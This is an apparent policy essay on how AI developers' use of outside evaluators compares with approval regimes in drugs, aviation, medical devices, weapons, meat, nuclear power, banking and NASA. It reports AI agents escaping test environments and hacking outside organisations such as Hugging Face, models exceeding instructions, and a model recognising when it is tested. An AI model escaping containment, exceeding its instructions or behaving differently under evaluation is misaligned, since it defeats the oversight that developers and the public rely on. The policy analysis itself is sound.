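
An adverse outside finding has about the same force under this text as in California. It could show that a developer's public statements were misleading or that the developer ignored its framework, but it could not delay a launch. The original rule would have given evaluators more influence, even without mentioning them, because a developer that released a model against their advice would have had to defend that decision as reasonable. California's governor vetoed a rule of this kind, and New York's had it removed through negotiation.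 Congress could still override the state laws by passing one of the bills now before it.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. An auditor that reports to a board committee could have considerable influence, much as Transluce may at OpenAI.

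The accord has no legal force, however. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, calls it a self-regulatory framework. A company that ignored its auditor would break a promise to the president, who described the accord as "morally binding", but no agency could fine it for that. The accord could still have an indirect legal effect. If a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls, a state could treat the claim as deceptive, like any other false statement to customers.

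### California's suit against OpenAI

California has tried to hold a developer to its public statements about safety. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His office had opened an investigation in September and issued a subpoena at the start of October.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws rather than SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can win on the fraud ground by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, without proving that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. The other is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. According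 to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the benefits of unsafe testing to society are too small to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online.

The state uses OpenAI's own safety statements against it. Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments they could not escape. He claims that OpenAI actually removed safeguards from its experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had already got out, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

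The complaint also contains a figure that outsiders had been unable to obtain and no evaluator had published. In response to a legal demand, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurs this somewhat when he describes the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents".

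OpenAI objected that the state had singled it out. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards, the Associated Press reported. It denied stonewalling the investigation, saying it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The state disagrees, and points to an agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

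OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests. But the state can sue one company without suing every company that behaves badly, and the number of agents involved made the Hugging Face attack unusual. OpenAI's more promising defence may be that it had described the risks openly. It had warned for years about AI-powered cyberattacks, and had disclosed in its system cards that its models sometimes exceeded their instructions.

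The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements by how many people they reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, based on a count of its misleading communications.

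The court order would probably matter more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. Courts sometimes appoint an independent monitor to check that a company obeys such an order. If a court did so here, the monitor would report any adverse finding to a judge, who could punish OpenAI for ignoring it. No evaluator's finding has that much force under the company's present agreements.

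Ho also hopes that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, will produce a fuller account of what happened. This could include outside findings that OpenAI never published, because a confidentiality agreement between a company and its evaluator does not normally keep documents from a court. Myrow cautions that a settlement before trial could end discovery early. No court had yet ruled on any of the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the filing.

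### Whether a court could judge a developer's reading of its framework

A court could most directly interpret a safety framework in a case under SB 53. If the attorney general sued a developer for not following its framework, the judge would have to decide what the framework required. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the judge would have had to decide whether the misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. The law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not the duty to comply, so a developer could not win simply by showing that it had sincerely interpreted its framework differently.

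A judge would find some promises much easier to enforce than others. If a framework says that staff must send every covered model's results to an advisory group, a judge can check the records to see whether they did. If it says that executives will make a "holistic judgment", a judge can check that they made one but has little basis for calling it wrong. Judges also tend to defer to specialists on technical questions, and the developer has more specialists than anyone else. An outside review such as METR's of the Opus 4.6 staff survey would help, because it identifies errors that a judge can see without understanding AI research.

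Any such ruling would come after the release, perhaps by years, and would apply to a framework the developer might have replaced by then. The prospect of a ruling could also encourage developers to promise less. A company that commits to a specific test score can lose a lawsuit over it, while one that describes its "approach" in general terms probably cannot. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but does not require developers to commit to specific figures on any of them.

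The current suit is less likely to produce a ruling on thresholds. The judge may have to compare OpenAI's safety statements and internal policies with what its staff did, but the state's case is mainly about containment and monitoring. The state can win even if OpenAI is right that the models behind the July attack had not reached the Critical level, because a company can mislead the public about its test environment regardless of what its models can do.

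The suit may nonetheless change how developers treat adverse findings before a release. Foreseeability is central to the state's case, and a written warning from a qualified outsider is strong evidence that a company could have foreseen a harm. A developer's lawyers would have reason to insist that the company reply in writing to the evaluator who reported the fourteen laboratory problems. They might also advise the company not to commission tests if it would not want the results on record. A duty to seek outside findings, such as the one in the European Code, makes it harder to avoid such tests.

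| Instrument | What the developer must do about outside findings | What an adverse finding could force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing specific, since it may test in-house | Nothing directly; the Commission may investigate and can then restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Seek independent tests for each systemic risk, with two exemptions; give the reports to the AI Office and justify the decision to proceed | A justification to the AI Office; a delay only if the developer itself finds the risk unacceptable |
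| California SB 53 | Explain its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved | Nothing before release; possible penalties if the developer misleads the public or breaks its framework |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing new, since the register covers auditors | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | No automatic effect on a launch that falls between audits |
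| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, much as in California | Nothing before release; possible penalties afterwards |
| White House Accord | Have an external auditor, as a voluntary promise | Nothing by law |

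## How other regulated industries divide testing from approval

In the United States and Europe, an AI developer can release a frontier model without anyone's permission. Makers of medicines, airliners and breast implants also run most of their own tests, but someone else must accept the results before they can sell a new product. Some industries have inspectors on the premises instead, and the US military and NASA make their own decisions but must first hear an independent opinion.

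| Field | Who tests | Who reads the result | Who decides | What an adverse result forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New medicines (US) | The maker, while a monitoring committee watches the data | The regulator's staff, sometimes with outside advisers | The regulator | No sale without approval, but an adverse vote by the advisers forces nothing |
| Airliners (US) | The manufacturer | Employees of the manufacturer who act for the regulator, and the regulator's staff | The regulator | No certificate if the regulator finds a breach of its rules |
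| Higher-risk medical devices (EU) | The manufacturer | A private "notified body" that the manufacturer hires | The notified body | No certificate and no sale |
| Major weapons (US) | The armed services | An independent director in the Pentagon | Other Pentagon officials | A report to Congress before full production, which may then go ahead |
| Meat (US) | Government inspectors and the plant | The inspector | The inspector, subject to appeal | The meat cannot go on sale |
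| Nuclear plants (US) | The operator, with resident inspectors checking | The regulator's staff | The regulator | Repairs or a shutdown, if the regulator orders them |
| Large banks (US) | The bank and its examiners | The examiners | The bank's supervisor | A demand for correction, with penalties if the supervisor chooses |
| NASA crewed flights | The programme's engineers | Engineers and safety staff outside the programme | The programme manager, with appeals up to NASA's head | A hearing at a higher level |

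### A regulator that overruled its advisers

An American drug company must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first tests a new drug on people. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin. To sell the drug, the company must supply substantial evidence that the drug works and then wait for approval, even if the FDA misses its own deadline. Inconclusive evidence therefore keeps a drug off the market, much as it would keep safeguards on an AI model under the rule-out standard.

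A drug company runs and pays for its own trials. In a large trial, an independent data monitoring committee sees the results first and advises the company whether to continue. Biogen had such a committee for aducanumab, a drug meant to clear the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the committee's analysis indicated that Biogen's two large trials of the drug were unlikely to succeed, and Biogen stopped both.

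Biogen then went back to the FDA with further analysis, in which one trial appeared to show a benefit and the other did not. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the staffs of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over the following year. The agency and the company also wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisory committee. The FDA had previously done this only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement, but its own statisticians had doubts about Aduhelm.

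In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee considered Biogen's drug aducanumab. Ten of its 11 members voted against the drug and one was uncertain, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The FDA usually follows such votes but does not have to. In April 2021, a council of the agency's own experts also gave an unfavourable opinion on ordinary approval. Three weeks later, the FDA told Biogen that it would consider the drug for accelerated approval, which accepts an effect on a biological marker if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit for patients. Aducanumab reduced one such marker, amyloid, and the FDA approved it that June without asking the committee about accelerated approval. The agency gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete a trial to confirm that patients benefited.

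Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, said that by taking such steps the FDA "damages its own credibility" (Fortune, 2022). FDA reviewers wrote detailed replies to the critics and cited data on two similar drugs, according to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*. One of those drugs slowed patients' decline in a large trial in 2022, so the theory behind the approval had some merit, though that result did not prove that aducanumab worked. An internal FDA review found that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the application were appropriate, as Biogen pointed out in a statement to Good Morning America. The review also found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint document had been a mistake.

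The FDA approved the drug on a ground its advisers had not considered. A rule requiring the agency to send any new ground for approval back to the same advisers would have prevented this without giving them a veto. An AI regulator that consulted outside evaluators would need a similar rule. Otherwise, if biologists advised that a model had crossed a threshold, officials could approve its release on a ground the biologists had never considered.

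The working group also illustrates the risk of combining testing with approval. The UK's AI Security Institute met OpenAI about once a week in 2025, and ChatGPT agent became safer as a result. Such close contact would be much more worrying if the institute also decided whether the product could go on sale.

Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, did most to limit the drug's use. Biogen had projected peak revenue of up to $18 billion a year and expected more than 85% of patients to be on Medicare. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies, and within weeks Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation. Medicare could do this without overruling the FDA because it controlled its own payments and could judge the evidence for itself.

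### Manufacturers' employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner, but for more than 50 years it has relied on manufacturers' staff to do some of the checking. Under a system the FAA set up in 2005, companies such as Boeing run units of employees, called "authorized representatives", who judge on its behalf whether designs meet its rules. The FAA is supposed to review novel and safety-critical designs itself.

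The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that the FAA had delegated too much certification work to Boeing. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to the company. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if the software activated repeatedly, but Boeing did not properly address them. Four representatives also knew that a test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to respond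 to the software, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. The House staff found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers on the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In October 2018 and March 2019, the software forced two aircraft into dives from which the pilots could not recover, and 346 people died.

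The FAA's managers were not a reliable safeguard either. They overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. After the first MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash.

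The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The process still left the FAA with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS, partly because its guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing model. Boeing's staff had exploited this weakness by describing the software as an addition to an older system, and an authorized representative agreed. They did so because of a concern, recorded in the minutes of a 2013 meeting, that presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

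AI developers have a similar incentive under the European Union's Code of Practice, because a signatory that describes a major change as a minor one may avoid having to use outside evaluators.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each authorized representative. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature. Manufacturers must tell the agency about systems that act on the controls without a pilot's command, and a supervisor who interferes with a representative's work breaks the law. Boeing separately agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation, according to DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021).

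Congress kept the delegation system because the FAA could not hire enough engineers to replace it. DOT OIG warned in February 2021 that it was still unclear whether the FAA could spot the next high-risk problem at Boeing, and made 14 recommendations, all of which the agency accepted. It wrote that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Three years later, an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against representatives, for instance through their pay. Congress also softened one of the Act's reforms, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. When Boeing's two remaining MAX versions were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

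Flying was generally safe while manufacturers' staff did much of the certification work, with one passenger death on an American airline between 2010 and 2018. This delegation failed on a new feature that only the manufacturer understood, when the employees who understood it had reasons to stay quiet. AI developers' safety staff are in much the same position, except that no law makes them answerable to a regulator.

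### A private gatekeeper that the manufacturer pays

European medical device regulation comes closest to giving private evaluators a veto. Manufacturers can themselves declare that simple products meet the rules. For a higher-risk device such as a breast implant, the manufacturer must apply to a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has approved for this work. The notified body reviews the design and audits the factory, and the manufacturer cannot sell the device without the body's certificate. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fee.

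The German firm TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its application. According to a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and in that period never examined its business records or had the implants tested. A patient who sued the firm argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

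The French regulator discovered the silicone during an inspection in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants. By then, surgeons had put PIP's products into several hundred thousand women worldwide.

The fee may have discouraged TÜV Rheinland from looking harder, but the rest of the arrangement is enough to explain the failure. TÜV Rheinland could withhold a certificate, and nobody disputed which silicone PIP was supposed to use. But the European court found that the rules gave a notified body no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong. PIP could therefore control what TÜV Rheinland saw. An AI evaluator that may speak only to approved employees has the same problem, and giving it the power to block a release would not solve it.

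The European Union has since tightened the rules. Notified bodies must audit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same device, and must disclose any earlier refusal, so it cannot secretly seek a more lenient one. For some of the riskiest implants, the notified body must also consult a public panel of experts. It must fully justify any departure from the panel's opinion, whereas AI evaluators have no comparable right to a justification when a developer disagrees with their findings.

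Too few notified bodies qualified under the stricter rules to reassess existing devices in time, so in 2023 the European Union postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices and 2028 for the others. Giving today's few dozen AI evaluation organisations a veto would probably create a similar backlog, and the authorities would face the same choice between waiting and relaxing the rule.

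### A report that must arrive before the decision

Congress created the office of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it doubted the armed services' accounts of their own weapons. The services still run the tests, but the director approves the test plans. Before a major weapon can move from limited to full production, the director must report to the Defense Secretary and to committees of Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may then proceed even if the report is unfavorable.

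In November 2000 the director reported that the Marine Corps' V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, was effective but too unreliable to be suitable for operations. The Navy postponed its decision on full production. That December a crash killed four Marines, and the Pentagon grounded the fleet and reworked the aircraft before approving full production in 2005. The Navy had begun to hesitate before the crash, but it is hard to say how much the report would have achieved by itself.

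The F-35 fighter shows how the Pentagon can get around the rule. The Pentagon did not approve full production until March 2024, after the director had reported, but by then the manufacturer had delivered almost 1,000 aircraft under what the law still treated as limited production. A staged release of an AI model could have the same problem if the first stage reaches millions of customers, because a check before the second stage would then protect very few people.

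Even so, such a rule would be among the easiest to adopt for AI. In the example of the model that solved fourteen of twenty laboratory problems, the developer could not release the model until a named public body had received the evaluator's report. The developer could still release it on 1 March, whatever the findings, but officials would know about the fourteen problems beforehand. The rule would also have required the AI Security Institute's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with earlier models to reach officials before the launch instead of 25 days after it.

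The rule depends on the director's office having staff to write the report. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size, but its statutory duty stayed the same.

### Inspectors on the premises

Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents for embedded assessments. Inspectors in all three industries work close to the companies they oversee, but an adverse finding has a very different effect in each.

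An American slaughterhouse cannot produce meat for commercial sale without a federal inspector. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, inspectors examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards, and nobody may sell the meat without the government's mark. An inspector who finds a problem can condemn a carcass, stop the line or withhold the mark. The plant can appeal, but the meat stays where it is during the appeal. The government pays for inspection during normal hours, and the plant pays for overtime at rates the government sets.

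This arrangement makes the plant depend on the inspector. When budget cuts threatened to send inspectors home without pay in 2013, thousands of plants faced closure, and Congress quickly moved $55 million to keep the inspectors working. The industry lobbied for its inspectors because it could not sell anything without them. AI developers can release a model without an evaluator, so they do not have the same interest in keeping evaluators well staffed.

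The law also limits how much inspection work the government can hand back to plants. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled against an experiment in which plant employees sorted carcasses while government inspectors watched, because the law required the inspectors to inspect the meat themselves. The Agriculture Department later redesigned the programme, and the courts accepted the new version.

A regulator with the power to block unsafe products can still approve those whose hazards its inspections cannot detect. In 1993, hamburgers contaminated with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* killed four children in the United States, although the meat had passed inspection. Inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell, which cannot reveal bacteria. The government then required plants to control hazards throughout production and began testing for salmonella, but in 2001 an appeals court stopped it from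 closing a Texas plant that had repeatedly failed those tests. The court reasoned that salmonella in the finished meat did not prove that conditions in the plant were unsanitary, since it could have arrived with the raw meat. An AI law that let officials act only on proof of poor safety practice could likewise leave them unable to stop a dangerous model made by a careful developer.

Inspectors at US nuclear power plants cannot shut down a reactor themselves, but they report problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, with free access to the site, and normally moves them after seven years to keep them from growing too close to the staff. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to close it for inspection by the end of the year. The operator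 resisted, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown.

Bank examiners can accumulate findings for years without forcing a change. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not acted with enough force or urgency. Embedded evaluators who file quarterly reports could build up a similar record at an AI developer, so each finding needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

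### Separation inside NASA

NASA's reforms after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia are the closest match to an AI developer's internal decisions, because the same organisation built the system, judged the risk and launched it. Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them.

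That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof that it was safe. In effect, managers had dropped the rule-out standard in the middle of a mission, and without the images the engineers could not meet the new one. An AI developer does something similar if it gives its evaluators three days to test a model and then demands proof that the model is dangerous.

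The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA adopted a looser version. Engineers, safety staff and doctors now have their own chains of command outside each programme, and they can take an objection past the programme manager, up to the head of the agency.

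NASA used the new arrangement before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2006. Its chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, listened to them and decided to launch. The two officials did not appeal further, partly because the crew could take refuge on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that does not settle who was right, since earlier shuttles had also returned safely after losing foam.

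An AI developer could copy this without a new law by giving its safety staff a separate budget, a direct route to the board, and no bonuses tied to launch dates. That would be an improvement at companies whose frameworks provide little or no internal challenge to management. But the final decision would still rest with an executive who, unlike Griffin, has competitors and may be about to sell shares.

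### Payment, power and standards

Companies often pay for their own inspections, and this does not always compromise the inspector. Drug companies and nuclear operators pay for much of the FDA's and the NRC's work through fees set by law, but they can't switch regulators. PIP could have gone to another notified body. Brundage and colleagues recount that Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting in the same period, and failed to expose the fraud that destroyed the company. An inspector is more likely to be compromised when the company can choose its inspector and has other work to offer. Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic put it closer to Andersen's position than to the FDA's.

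A regulator's power to stop an activity is most useful before the activity begins. A drug or a carcass cannot be sold until an official approves it, so delay hurts the company. The 737 MAX after its first crash, the Davis-Besse reactor and Silicon Valley Bank were all in operation when officials became worried, and stopping them would have caused immediate disruption that officials had to justify. Each time they waited, and the delay made matters worse. The European Commission is in a similar position with AI, because it can withdraw a model but has no say before release. Given these cases, the Commission will probably use this power late and have the most difficulty withdrawing a model that millions of people already depend on.

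The power to refuse or withdraw approval also achieves little without information. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, and TÜV Rheinland could have withdrawn PIP's certificate, but neither knew the facts that would have justified doing so. Unannounced inspections and a duty to disclose unfavorable test results would have helped more than a stronger veto.

Clear standards work well against dangers that people already understand. For example, any laboratory could have tested the silicone in PIP's breast implants. But the Boeing 737 MAX complied with the rules and still crashed twice, because the rules were not written with software like MCAS, its automated flight-control system, in mind.

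These examples overrepresent failures, because committees investigate disasters and rarely study approvals that went well. They are more useful for understanding how such systems fail than for estimating how often they do.

### Where AI is different

Regulators of food, drugs and aircraft test against standards that took decades to develop. Brundage and colleagues note that food safety has had more than a century of research behind it. For AI, there is no agreed test of whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help with a weapon. A score on twenty laboratory problems, like the amyloid reading in the aducanumab case, is an indirect sign of an effect that nobody has measured. The FDA could order a trial to measure the drug's effect, though the answer might not arrive until 2029. An AI regulator that ordered a similar study would get the result long after the developer had replaced the model.

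An AI regulator could still make this judgement, since the FDA also has to judge indirect evidence. But its early decisions would be easier to dispute and to challenge in court, as the salmonella case suggests.

The pace of release is the harder problem. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in ten months. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release four models in that time. Manufacturers of flu vaccines change the strains every year, and the FDA accepts the updated vaccine without new clinical trials because the manufacturing method stays the same. A regulator could partly solve the problem in a similar way, by giving a full review to a new generation of models and a short one to updates. But someone would have to decide which models count as updates, and Boeing's handling of MCAS is a good reason not to leave that decision to the developer.

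Meat inspectors keep up with production because they are always present and each check takes little time. Charnock and colleagues argue for continuous embedded assessment partly because AI abilities advance quickly. But presence alone would not be enough for AI, because carcasses are much alike, while each new model may have abilities that nobody has thought to test.

A model can also do harm before it goes on sale, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. For that period, the FDA's rule for human trials is a better precedent than its rule for sales. Under a similar rule, a developer could notify a regulator before its staff began using a new model widely, and go ahead after 30 days unless the regulator objected. If the regulator failed to reply, the developer would wait at most a month.

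Unlike drugs, Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when they were being tested. The company installed software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced the pollution in the exhaust only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, and regulators responded by adding road tests to laboratory tests. Frontier models can also recognise tests, as Apollo found with GPT-6 Astra, although nobody designed them to. The equivalent of a road test for AI is to examine how models behave in ordinary use, and most records of that use belong to the developer.
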